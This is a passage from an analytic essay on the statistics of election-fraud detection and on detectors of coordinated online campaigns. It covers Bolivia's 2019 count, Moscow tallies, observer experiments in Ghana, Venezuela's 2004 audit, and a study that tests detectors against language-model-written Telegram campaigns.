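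His reply is consistent with his definition of fraud, which covers distortions of voters' intentions even when nobody acted improperly. But that definition makes the estimate nearly useless for judging whether anyone cheated. If ordinary enthusiasm can produce 225,440 "fraudulent" votes, comparing that number with the margin of victory is misleading.

The Election Truth Alliance said it had run several tests to avoid relying on a single method. One was Shpilkin's method, which also treats high turnout combined with high support as suspicious. Enthusiastic Trump supporters could set off both tests, so agreement between the tests adds little evidence of fraud. The group cited Mebane's findings when it sued for a hand count. A judge dismissed the case, and the group refiled it in August 2026 without those findings.

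### Trying the model on honest elections

The most extensive check so far is *Fraud Detection Without Specificity* (Kim, 2026), which ran eforensics 228 times on South Korean elections from 2002 to 2025 and on synthetic versions of them. The synthetic elections had the same overall distributions of turnout and vote share as the real ones, but no fraud. The model still classified 5 to 31% of their counting units as fraudulent, and labeled as many as 8.7 million votes fraudulent in a single run.

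Across 58 comparisons, the estimates for real and synthetic elections had a correlation of 0.98. The largest estimates for real elections came from presidential contests between 2002 and 2012, before early voting and the recent allegations, and exceeded the estimate for the disputed 2020 election. Kim also reversed the model to look for fraud that favoured conservatives and found the same problem.

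The correlation between the two sets of estimates is less decisive than it looks, because Kim matched the synthetic elections to the real distributions, so they would reproduce some of the effects of any real fraud. But the amount of fraud the model finds in fraud-free data is a serious problem however closely the estimates agree. Kim concludes that recalibration cannot fix the model, because a threshold high enough to prevent the false alarms would remove almost everything it detects.

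Mebane prefers to check the model against real elections. In slides for a July 2024 talk, he compared its estimates with official rulings on France's 2017 parliamentary election and the 2006 presidential elections in Mexico and Uganda. Places with more estimated fraud were more likely to have annulled results or confirmed irregularities. This suggests the estimates contain some information, but it does not measure how often the model flags honest precincts. For France and Mexico, Mebane also divided the estimated fraud by the margin of victory. A narrow margin raises this figure and may also give a court more reason to annul the result, which could explain part of the link.

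The political scientist Kirill Kalinin, Mebane's former student, told Walker and Huseman that methods like eforensics work well on autocracies but that he was less sure about democracies. One possible reason is that a flag is more likely to be correct where fraud is common, even if the error rate is the same everywhere.

### Bolivia's late-counted votes

A dispute over Bolivia's 2019 presidential election was about how an honest count should change over time. President Evo Morales needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a runoff. On election night, with about 83% of the preliminary count complete, he led by 7.87 points. Officials then published no updates for almost 24 hours, after which his lead was 10.15 points.

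The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, called the change drastic and hard to explain. Its final audit report described "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count". By then Morales had resigned under pressure from the military and fled to Mexico.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, argued that an honest count should have moved towards Morales. Officials chose poll workers at random from the voters at each booth, so booths with less educated voters tended to have less educated poll workers, who took slightly longer to finish. Less educated voters were also more likely to support Morales. At the busiest point, the count moved so fast that a ten-minute delay could shift a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the count. The trend became much flatter when the researchers allowed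 for education, region and how rural an area was.

An honest count could also have produced a sudden jump. Staff checked each tally sheet before adding it to the preliminary count, but they stopped overnight and then worked through the waiting sheets in random order. Suppose a candidate's share rises steadily from 10% on the first of 100 sheets to 60% on the last. If checking stops after 50 sheets, the share jumps from about 35% on the last sheet before the break to an average of 48% after it.

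The OAS had placed its jump at a different point, when 95% of the preliminary count was complete. Idrobo and colleagues concluded that the OAS's charting method had created this jump. The method drew a curve by averaging nearby results, but next to the 95% line it could average only results on one side. When support is rising, the average is therefore too low just before the line and too high just after it, which looks like a jump. Fitting sloping lines instead made the jump disappear. A formal test estimated a jump of 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. This result is not evidence of a surge, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

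In *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis*, Nooruddin (2020) defended his analysis for the OAS. Idrobo and colleagues had criticised him for omitting about 4% of tally sheets. He replied that those sheets had no preliminary time stamps, so he could not place them on the chart and had reported them separately. He also wrote that the method his critics recommended did not change his findings, and that he had never alleged fraud. His point about the time stamps is reasonable, but his critics' formal test is better evidence about the jump than either side's charts.

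The code Nooruddin released also revealed a mistake in another OAS chart, which seemed to show a similar surge in the slower official count. David Rosnick of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a think tank critical of the OAS, found that the time stamps were sorted alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m. The surge disappeared when they were sorted chronologically. According to CEPR's *OAS Continues to Dodge Accountability for Actions in the 2019 Bolivian Election*, Nooruddin has acknowledged at least some of the mistakes, but the OAS has not retracted the analysis.

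Idrobo and colleagues say their work does not show that the election was free of fraud. The OAS also reported other kinds of evidence, including a hidden computer server, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019). Mistakes in the charts don't show whether those allegations are true.

Mebane also analysed this election, and his conclusion depended on how he subtracted the fraudulent votes. *Evidence Against Fraudulent Votes Being Decisive in the Bolivia 2019 Election* (2019) estimated 22,520 fraudulent votes for Morales, at 274 of 34,551 voting tables. Removing them left Morales with a lead of 10.2 points, enough to avoid a runoff. Eight days later, Mebane added a paragraph with what he now considered the best formula. It counts each stolen vote twice in the margin, because one party gains the vote and the other loses it. This reduced the lead to 9.9 points,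 which would have required a runoff.

### Activists, fans and news aggregators

Groups of real people can cause similar false alarms on social media. Activists post the same slogan because an organiser sent it to them, and fans share the same video in the minute it comes out. News aggregators often post a headline within seconds of its publication. This coordination is real, so correcting for the number of tests won't remove these false alarms. Pacheco and colleagues' largest hashtag cluster came from a gun-control app, and Vargas and colleagues' classifier misclassified members of Congress as a disinformation campaign.

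Changes over time can mislead analysts too. If support for a proposal rises sharply overnight in a worldwide conversation, an operator may have switched on a network of personas, or people in another time zone may have woken up. As in Bolivia, the analyst needs to know who normally arrives late.

A bot detector does not reliably separate these groups from personas. Botometer gave high scores to many of the Phoenix accounts, although people ran at least some of them, and the Chilean study's criteria flagged accounts in every community as bots.

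Someone who is wrongly flagged can lose their account in the middle of a political argument. A public accusation can do wider damage, because it lets opponents dismiss a genuine movement as fake. The Korean experiment was about elections rather than accounts, but it suggests that people take such an accusation more seriously when it comes from an expert.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

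An analyst can avoid many of these mistakes by settling the following points before examining any suspects:

1. **What a flag will lead to.** If someone will simply read the flagged accounts, a test with 45% correct flags may be good enough. It is much too inaccurate for suspending accounts or accusing people in public.

2. **Which data are known to be clean.** For an election test, these could be results that nobody disputes, such as Sweden's in 2002. For accounts, they should include matched ordinary users and real activists who coordinate openly, like the German vaccination campaigners in Schoch and colleagues' study. Simulations are also useful, but they should include innocent enthusiasm as well as independent behaviour.

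3. **How often the test flags clean data.** The analyst should run the complete procedure on part of the clean data, choose a threshold, and measure the error rate on the rest. Low error rates require large samples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,350, the analyst would need about 7,000 clean accounts without a single flag.

4. **How errors differ between political groups.** Error rates have differed between groups on Telegram, and an overall average can hide this. Suppose the 990,000 real people in the opening example are evenly divided between two parties. Error rates of 0.5% and 1.5% average 1%, but the test would wrongly flag 2,475 supporters of one party and 7,425 of the other.

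5. **Which test and threshold will count.** The analyst should write down the null model, the formula, the threshold and the correction for multiple tests. The OAS described its own 95% dividing line as arbitrary. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, criticise two other researchers, Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, for changing their hypothesis. Escobari and Hoover first looked for fraud during the pause in the count, then treated a trend across the whole evening as fraud that had grown gradually. Rosnick (2022) concluded that their methods detect fraud where none exists. If the analyst does change a test after seeing the suspects, the new version needs a fresh trial on clean data, and the report should include the original result.

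## What happens when the operator knows the tests

Fixing a test in advance protects honest people from an analyst who might adjust it to fit the suspects. But if the analyst also publishes the test, officials who invent results and operators who run personas can check their work against it. Election analysts have discussed this problem for years, and researchers have now measured how well several detectors of coordinated accounts work when operators know the test.

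### Digits that fit too well

Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* for the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. They concluded that a skilled adversary can always invent results that pass any set of tests. Better tests would not remove the problem, because no test has high power against every kind of manipulation. Bochsler and colleagues were particularly wary of standard packages like the one in Hicken and Mebane's handbook, since fraudsters can learn from a fixed list which tests their figures have to pass.

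Kalinin and Mebane (2017), in *When the Russians fake their election results*, reported that second digits in Russia's 2016 parliamentary election averaged 4.187, and last digits averaged 4.5. These exactly matched the averages expected under Benford's law for second digits and if all ten digits were equally common for last digits. Almost all the other statistics differed from what the two researchers expected. They suspected that someone in the Russian government had read the research on election fraud and arranged the match as a taunt.

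By a rough calculation, the match is odd but not extraordinary. With about 90,000 precincts, the mean second digit would vary by about 0.01 in either direction even if the counts followed Benford's law perfectly. It would round to 4.187 only about 4% of the time. A last-digit mean of 4.500 would be equally rare, so one set of counts would match on both about once in 600 honest elections. But Kalinin and Mebane checked turnout and every party with more than a million votes, so a match in at least one set was more likely than that and is weak evidence that anyone planned it.

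If officials did arrange the digits, they hid very little. Kalinin and Mebane still estimated nearly two million fraudulent votes, and Shpilkin's turnout method found 12.6 million anomalous votes in the same election.

### The rewritten Moscow tallies

Shpilkin's method misses votes switched between parties, because switching leaves turnout unchanged. After the September 2026 election, Shukshin found signs of manipulation in about one in 20 sets of Moscow results. In all 73 altered results he examined, someone had moved votes between parties rather than stuffing ballots. Some falsification also favoured A Just Russia, a small nationalist party, so a test for extra United Russia votes alone would have missed it.

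Polling station 2700 in western Moscow shows how large a change could be. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) gives both versions of its result:

| Party | Original tally | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 21.5% | 86.8% |
| Communist Party | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| New People | 29.5% | 2.0% |

These cases show that the method can miss large-scale fraud, but not that officials switched votes to evade the method. They may simply have found switching easier. Once a polling station has closed and observers know how many people voted, adding voters is harder than rewriting the party totals.

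Other officials left obvious traces in the same election. The analyst Boris Ovchinnikov told reporters that nearly all tally sheets with turnout above 75 to 85% had no connection to the ballots. According to Meduza, he pointed to identical percentages at different stations under the same local commission. Anyone seriously trying to pass statistical tests would have avoided that repetition, so some officials were probably more careful than others.

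Shukshin detected the change at station 2700 by comparing two records of the same vote. He said a member of the station's election commission had to "fight" for a copy of the original tally. Officials uploaded that tally overnight on 20–21 September, but no result appeared on the Central Election Commission's website until the afternoon of 22 September. Long delays like this could help analysts decide which tallies to check first. They are not evidence of fraud by themselves, since late results can differ from early ones for innocent reasons, as they did in Bolivia.

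### How parties in Ghana responded to observers

An experiment during Ghana's 2012 elections provides better evidence that cheats adapt. For *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2016), Asunka, Brierley and colleagues selected 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies and sent observers to a random 30%, 50% or 80% of those in each constituency.

Observers went to randomly chosen polling stations, so honest turnout should have been about the same with and without them. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at the observed stations, which suggests that some votes at the others were false. Voter intimidation occurred at 5% of observed stations, compared with 12% of unobserved ones.

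Some of the intimidation had moved to unobserved stations. In constituencies where the two main parties were evenly matched, intimidation at these stations was 24.3 percentage points more common when observer coverage was medium than when it was low. With high coverage, the difference was 9.8 points. But in party strongholds, higher coverage reduced intimidation even at unobserved stations. Asunka and colleagues suggest that parties gain little by intimidating their own supporters.

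Asunka and colleagues expected parties to move fraud to their strongholds, where local activists and officials could help them. The evidence for this is much weaker. At unobserved stations in strongholds, suspiciously high turnout was 2.4 points more common when observer coverage was highest than when it was low, a difference that chance could easily explain. The abstract of their published article presents the relocation of fraud as an established result, but their figures don't support that much confidence.

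The intimidation result also has two weaknesses. If parties move their activities away from observers, more observers should cause more displacement, but the increase in intimidation was smaller at high coverage than at medium coverage. The comparison also depends on the competitive constituencies with low coverage, of which there were probably only about five. The statistical evidence that intimidation moved is fairly strong, but exactly how much moved is uncertain.

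An earlier experiment in Ghana found a similar response during voter registration. *Brief 16* from EGAP, a research network that studies governance, reports that observers reduced fraud where they were present and that parties reacted to the observers' locations.

A platform should be cautious about treating a fall in flagged accounts as a fall in manipulation. If it looks for copied text, operators may stop copying but continue the campaign. Influence operations relied much less on retweets in 2024 than in 2016, but operators may have changed because language models made original posts easy to produce, rather than because they feared detection.

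### AI-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

The most detailed online test comes from *TeleTwin*, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis released in October 2026. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. The channels' subjects included the war in Gaza and the conflict between Israel and Iran. The results concern channels, which broadcast posts to subscribers, rather than ordinary personal accounts.

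Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added fictional channels with posts written by a language model to their copy of the data. They never put these posts on Telegram. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should flag, which researchers hardly ever know on a real platform.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which published ordinary posts about the news and some posts promoting an invented claim, such as that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The 20 configurations differed in wording, timing, links, size, how busy the news was and how often channels repeated the claim. The researchers generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

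They tested five detectors, which looked for identical text, shared links, synchronised posting, similar wording and similar meaning. The last of these used an embedding model that can match a post with its translation. The detectors that compared posts scored each pair of channels as

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n is the number of original posts from each channel. A channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest links. Without the division, large news channels came out on top because they covered the same events and published a great deal.

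The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Easier campaigns | AUC | Harder campaigns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts with a common link | 1.00 | Posts without one | 0.48–0.51 |
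| Synchronised posting | Posts within a few minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts hours apart | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.63–0.98 |
| Similar meaning | Claim repeated four times a day | 1.00 | Claim made once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Each of the first three detectors depends on a particular habit and fails when the campaign doesn't have it. Some AUCs are below 0.5. Real channels sometimes copy one another or post at the same moment, so the planted channels could look less coordinated than the real ones.

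Similar wording was a more robust signal. A reworded post about an invented relief group still has to mention the group, and few other posts contain its name. When the campaign used vague rumours instead, the AUC fell as low as 0.74. A campaign with only five channels had the lowest AUC, 0.63. The scoring may partly explain this, because each of those channels could have strong links to only four others.

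The detector for similar meaning did best by far. In all 18 configurations where channels repeated the claim four times a day, its AUC rounded to 1.00. At least 87% of its top-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. It did just as well when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. An operator who varies only the wording therefore leaves a strong signal, because the channels still have to make the same claim.

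### Why the quiet campaigns were missed

In the other two configurations, each of ten channels made a vague claim once a day. An analyst would usually start with the most suspicious channels, and few of those belonged to the campaign, despite AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87. Precision among the ten highest-ranked channels was 0.10 for the reworded campaign and 0.03 for the one in which each channel also wrote in its own voice. The 0.03 represents one campaign channel in the 30 top-ten places across the three versions.

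The campaign channels made up about 5% of the data, so ten channels picked at random would have an expected precision of 0.05. At the very top of the ranking, the detector was slightly better than random for one quiet campaign and no better for the other. The AUC can still be high because it covers the whole ranking. With an AUC of 0.87, a typical campaign channel ranks above 87% of the real channels, but about 25 real channels still rank above it.

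Suppose two coordinated channels each publish 196 posts in two weeks, and 56 posts from one match 56 from the other. Their similarity score is 56/196, or 0.29. A quieter coordinated pair, with 14 matches among 154 posts each, scores 0.09. Two honest channels that relay the same news agencies might have 60 matches among 500 posts each and score 0.12, ranking below the first pair but above the quieter one.

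Collecting data for longer would help only a little. After four weeks, all three pairs would have about twice as many matches and twice as many posts, so their scores would stay roughly the same. The scores would vary less by chance, but the honest pair would still have the highest score. A better null model might help by estimating how similar two channels should be if they relay the same agencies, but *TeleTwin* did not test one.

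Lowering the threshold catches more of the campaign but also flags many real channels. To find 80% of the channels in the harder quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. That is about four real channels for every fake, so only a fifth of the flags would be correct. The share of correct flags would be even lower on a platform where campaigns are rarer.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

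These errors affected some groups more than others. The table shows how many real channels two of the detectors flagged when Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels. The first column covers the harder quiet campaign, and the second covers the weeks around the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

| Group of real channels | Similar meaning, quiet campaign | Similar wording, wartime |
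|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | not given |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% | 56% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% | not given |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | not given |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

Some of these groups are very small. The 62.5% for Israeli channels is five out of eight. These channels had the lowest error rate with one detector and the highest with the other, which suggests that neither side was at a general disadvantage. The channels most at risk were those that resembled their neighbours, especially aggregators that relayed the same sources. This explanation is innocent, but it would not help a political group whose channels a platform had suspended.

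With four claims a day, the detector that looks for similar meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. A platform that wants to catch quieter campaigns therefore has to accept far more errors.

### Why every detector failed inside the simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors inside their simulated Telegram, where a single language model played 100 of the real channels and another 20 official and state-media channels repeated their real posts. When they added campaign channels, all five detectors failed. The detector for similar meaning had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 honest ones.

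Dilution contributed to the failure but can explain only a small part of it. The campaign channels published more ordinary posts than in the first experiment, so their claims made up about 8% of their output instead of 29%. But claims made up about 9% of output in the quiet campaigns on real Telegram, and the AUC there was still at least 0.87.

The main cause was that the simulated honest channels were too similar. With no campaign present, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. They all used the same model and reacted to the same official news, so they looked like one large campaign. They also concentrated on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, which were the subject of about half of their posts in a three-month run, compared with about a quarter of the real channels' posts.

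A campaign that persuaded honest channels also caused false positives. When some honest channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them began to restate its claims in their own words. None did so when they could not see the posts. The detector for similar meaning then wrongly flagged many of these persuaded channels, which accounted for 11 of about 65 false positives in each run with a reworded campaign.

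The result is mainly a warning about testing detectors in simulations. Real people use different models and sources, and many write their own posts. Still, something similar happened on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where one coordination network placed 97% of its agents in a single cluster. If more ordinary users let language models write for them, honest accounts will become more alike and harder to distinguish from campaigns.

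### What evasion costs

An operator with a language model can make the changes that defeat the first three detectors with almost no effort, but the campaign loses the benefits of the habits it abandons. Shared links bring readers to a website, and simultaneous posts can push a topic up a trending list. *TeleTwin* overlooks these losses when it describes the changes as free. Its experiment measured detection, not reach, so it cannot show how much influence a campaign would lose.

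Posting less has a more obvious drawback. Ten channels that each make a claim four times a day produce 560 such posts in two weeks, but at once a day they produce 140. The operator would need 40 channels to match the original output. Accounts are easy to register, but each one needs an audience, and a larger network gives other tests more creation dates and connections to examine. A detector that forces a campaign to cut its output by three quarters is therefore useful even if it never flags an account, though how useful depends on whether the remaining posts are enough for the operator's purpose.

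A shared writing style may be another problem for the operator. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier on short sequences of characters to distinguish simulated posts from real posts by the same channels. Its AUC was 0.96, even though the model was instructed to imitate those channels. Differences in subject matter could explain some of this, but the classifier reached only about 0.66 when it compared the real posts with older ones from the same channels. The gap is good evidence that this model had a recognisable style.

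The finding is less useful for detecting networks. The classifier learned from examples of one known model and may not work on another. It also separated AI-written posts from human ones but did not show which channels belonged together, and *TeleTwin* gives no results for it on the planted campaigns. Two honest people who use the same model to polish their posts might also share a style. The similarity between the simulated channels is more direct evidence that accounts using the same model can resemble each other, but some of that similarity arose because the channels read the same news.

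Another clue might be that personas are too consistent. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Olejnik gave eight political personas to four language models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 Reddit discussions. Another language model rated how well each reply fitted its persona, and the typical score was above 4 out of 5. A separate score for sticking to the persona's ideology usually varied by only about 6% between topics and rose when the persona had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik suggests that investigators look for accounts whose opinions and rhetoric hardly change between settings.

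This is a reasonable idea to test but not yet an established signal. Olejnik did not score any human replies for comparison, so the results don't show that 6% is unusually low. Committed activists can also be very consistent. The models received a description of the persona for every reply, and the judge was a version of one of the models it judged. Earlier research that Olejnik cites, however, found that most models express values less consistently than people do.

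The accounts' shared purpose is a more reliable signal than either of these, at least when a campaign is loud, but it does not distinguish members of the campaign from the channels they have persuaded. To tell them apart, Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend looking beyond content to account histories, changes in each account's network position and the direction of influence. The order of events could help, because persuaded accounts should adopt a claim only after seeing it. Their experiment could not test this properly because the planted channels had just two weeks of history.

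### Public, secret and changing tests

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for an operator to prepare for it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it works. David Rosnick found the sorting mistake in the OAS's Bolivian analysis after Nooruddin released his code, and other researchers could run eforensics on elections without fraud because the model was public. Had the methods been secret, the errors in both might have survived. People flagged by a secret test also have little chance of challenging the result, and platforms already withhold much of the data they would need to do so.

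Secrecy can also hide bad practice by the analyst. If nobody else knows which test the analyst planned to use, nobody can tell whether the analyst tried 20 and reported the most incriminating result. One solution is to deposit the full plan with an independent body before examining the suspected accounts, then publish it when the investigation ends. Even then, the test won't stay secret forever, because each round of suspensions reveals something about what the platform can detect.

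A test can also be public but unpredictable. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. Bochsler and colleagues explain that the audit limits the chance of confirming a wrong outcome even when a malicious opponent has altered the count. The method can be public because the opponent cannot control which ballots are sampled. The audit requires a complete and trustworthy set of paper ballots.

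Platforms could also select accounts at random. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accounts in a conversation are personas. If investigators choose 300 accounts at random to examine closely, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one persona, however ordinary its posts look. They would still have to recognise it, which is much harder than reading a ballot. They should also avoid revealing too early which accounts they chose. In Ghana, election observers wore official T-shirts and caps and stayed at one polling station all day, so party activists could easily see where they were.

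Combining tests makes it harder to disguise manipulation. In Vlasikha, officials at station 216 mixed the ballots, which made the longest run of identical votes less extreme, but the total number of runs was still extremely improbable. Podlazov and Makarov conclude that several tests may be necessary to reveal the full extent of fraud when forgers try to hide it.

Using more tests also produces more false alarms. If each of ten tests wrongly flags 1% of honest groups, together they could flag as many as 10%. An analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring two tests to agree, but Bochsler and colleagues point out that some irregularities are visible to only one test. *TeleTwin* scored its five detectors separately, so it provides no evidence of how well a combination would work against quiet campaigns.

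How much to publish should depend on what the test is for. A platform that uses a test only to choose accounts for its staff to read has a fair case for keeping the details private, provided that independent researchers can measure the test's errors. Anyone who makes a public accusation based on a test needs to publish the method so that others can check it. Researchers can also publish a detector without publishing material that someone could use to attack it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their detector code, campaign labels and results, but withheld the campaign texts and the prompts that produced them. Other researchers can request the program that generated the campaigns.

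## From a statistical flag to a proven operation

Whether a test is public or secret, someone has to confirm its flags with evidence that does not depend on a null model. Election observers have several good ways to do this, while social media investigators have fewer. Operators' mistakes, tips, or records that only companies hold exposed most of the AI-run operations that these investigators have confirmed.

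### How observers confirm an election anomaly

The simplest evidence comes from observers at the polling station. An observer who counted 300 voters can contradict a return that reports 700, as the Polish team did with video from Kabardino-Balkaria.

A second kind of evidence is a copy of the tally sheet that officials sign when they finish counting. If the copy differs from the published result, somebody changed the figures later, as happened at Moscow's station 2700. With a large collection of copies, people can challenge a national result. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines. These sheets showed its candidate with about two thirds of the vote, but the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner and did not publish results by machine.

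Observers can also organise a parallel count, in which they record the results that officials announce at a random sample of polling stations and use them to estimate the national result. If a party's share varies between similarly sized stations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate within about 0.9 points, 95% of the time. A parallel count can expose changes that officials make after the stations announce their results, but not ballot stuffing, because the figures the observers record are already inflated.

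A risk-limiting audit goes back to the paper ballots. In a simple version for two candidates, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. Suppose officials reported 60% for the winner. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After w ballots for the winner and l for the loser, the score is

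$$T = 1.2^{w} \times 0.8^{l}$$

The auditors confirm the outcome when the score reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to raise the score by a fifth or lower it by a fifth, so the average score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner actually lost, so the audit confirms a wrong outcome at most 5% of the time. If the score never reaches 20, the auditors keep going until they have counted every ballot by hand.

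When the winner really has 60% of the vote, this takes about 150 ballots on average. At 52%, it takes about 3,800, because a narrow lead is harder to distinguish from a tie. The size of the electorate makes little difference. However, such an audit would have counted the contents of Vlasikha's swapped bag as real votes.

### Venezuela's disputed sample

An audit is worth little if someone can predict which ballots it will examine. That was the central complaint about Venezuela's August 2004 referendum on whether to remove President Hugo Chávez. Officially, 41% voted Yes and he stayed in office. The voting machines had printed a paper ballot for each vote, so the count could be checked.

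*In Search of the Black Swan* (Hausmann and Rigobon, 2011) describes two attempts to audit the vote. On the first night, officials were supposed to count 192 boxes of paper ballots but counted only 78. For the second audit, three days after the vote, the electoral council refused to use a random number generator proposed by the Carter Center, an American organisation observing the vote. The council used its own program on its own computer, and a pro-government member supplied the starting number. Such a program always produces the same list from the same starting number, so anyone who knew the number before the vote could have worked out which boxes the auditors would open. The council also chose the boxes 24 hours before opening them, which left time to tamper with them.

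Hausmann and Rigobon then tested whether the audited precincts looked like a random sample. Activists had collected signatures for the referendum the previous November. Yes votes were about 10% higher relative to signatures in the audited precincts than in the rest. When they drew 1,000 random samples from the other precincts, fewer than 1% showed a difference that large. They suggested that someone might have altered the results in, for example, 3,000 of the 4,580 automated precincts and steered the audit towards the other 1,580. In that case, auditors who chose just ten precincts at random would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of finding only clean ones, but with a rigged selection they could have opened hundreds of boxes and found nothing.

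This was only a possibility. The Carter Center examined the council's program and concluded that the sample was random. Hausmann and Rigobon also argued that exit polls and signatures overestimated the Yes vote in the same precincts, which they took as a sign of fraud because the errors in the two measures should be unrelated. That assumption is doubtful because Súmate, the group that had organised the signatures and asked for the study, also ran one of the exit polls. Government supporters who avoided its petition may have avoided its interviewers too.

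The council could have prevented much of the dispute by choosing the boxes in public, after the results were final. Some American auditors roll ten-sided dice in front of an audience to produce the starting number for the random selection.

Hausmann and Rigobon also explain why auditors need paper records. If the machines moved 30% of Yes votes to No in every precinct, each signature would correspond to about 0.5 Yes votes instead of 0.7, but the relationship would be just as regular. Only a count of the paper records or some other outside information would expose the change. Similarly, a test that compares online communities would miss an operator who added personas to every community in the same proportion, because it would find no difference between them.

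### Checking 59 accounts

Random checks on accounts can also put an upper limit on the share of fakes in a large conversation. If a share p of the accounts is fake, the probability that n randomly chosen accounts are all genuine is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With p at 5% and n at 59, this is 4.85%. An analyst who checks 59 accounts and finds that every one is genuine can therefore reject a fake share of 5% or more at 95% confidence. With 58 accounts the probability is 5.1%, just too high. Smaller shares need larger samples:

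| Fake share to rule out | Accounts to check, all of which must be genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding 59 genuine accounts does not mean that the conversation is free of personas. If 200 of 10,000 accounts are personas, a random sample of 59 will miss all of them about 30% of the time. Those 200 might also write far more than their share of the posts, and a sample of accounts only estimates how many participants are fake. To estimate how much of the conversation is fake, the analyst should draw posts at random and check who wrote them. If the personas wrote 20% of the posts, a sample of 59 posts would almost certainly include at least one of theirs.

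The sample has to be unpredictable here as well. An operator who knew which accounts a platform would examine could have people run those accounts by hand for a few days. The platform may also have its own interest in the result, as Venezuela's council did. Twitter told investors for years that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts, an estimate based on random samples its staff reviewed. Elon Musk disputed the figure in 2022 while trying to back out of buying the company. Outsiders could not repeat the check because the reviewers used private data.

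### Why an account is harder to read than a ballot

The calculation assumes that the analyst can tell a genuine account from a persona. An auditor can usually see at once which candidate a ballot names, but a persona's profile and posts may look as convincing as those of a genuine account.

Reviewers need a larger sample if their check misses some fake personas. If they recognise a persona only half the time, they need 119 accounts instead of 59 to rule out a 5% share. If they recognise 24%, the rate for newer bots in the experiment that Cresci cites, they need 249. No sample is large enough if the operator's personas pass the check every time. A check can also reject real people. If it rejects 1% of them, it has a 45% chance of rejecting at least one of 59 genuine accounts.

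Some real people will also ignore a request to prove who they are. If the analyst excludes accounts that don't reply, personas can avoid detection by staying silent, but counting all of those accounts as fake would mislabel real people who distrust strangers. When election auditors cannot find a sampled ballot, they assume the worst case for the reported winner. That assumption is sensible when deciding whether to keep counting, but it is a poor reason to suspend someone's account.

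The most direct solution is to ask users for identity documents. This makes mass registration much harder than a phone check does, which costs an operator about 10 cents, but it also creates a record of who said what. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. Document checks also exclude people without papers and endanger dissidents if their government can obtain the records.

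Proof of personhood is less intrusive. It aims to show that an account belongs to a real person who has not already registered, without revealing who that person is. In one design, a trusted issuer gives each person a single digital credential. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that the credential is valid, and each website gets a different pseudonym, so websites cannot combine their records to track someone. The issuer must still ensure that nobody registers twice. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, and regulators in several countries, including Spain, have ordered it to stop collecting such data.

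Even a perfect credential would show only that a person obtained the account, not who writes its posts. The paid teenagers in Phoenix would have passed the check, and so would the owners of the hijacked Bluesky accounts. People could also rent their credentials to an operator. Proof of personhood would still make 500 personas much more expensive, because the operator would need 500 people.

Requiring everyone to identify themselves would therefore place a heavy burden on users in return for incomplete evidence. An audit needs to check only the accounts in the sample, and a platform can begin with the login and device records it already has. Independent auditors could inspect those records without publishing anyone's name.

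### How AI-run operations came to light

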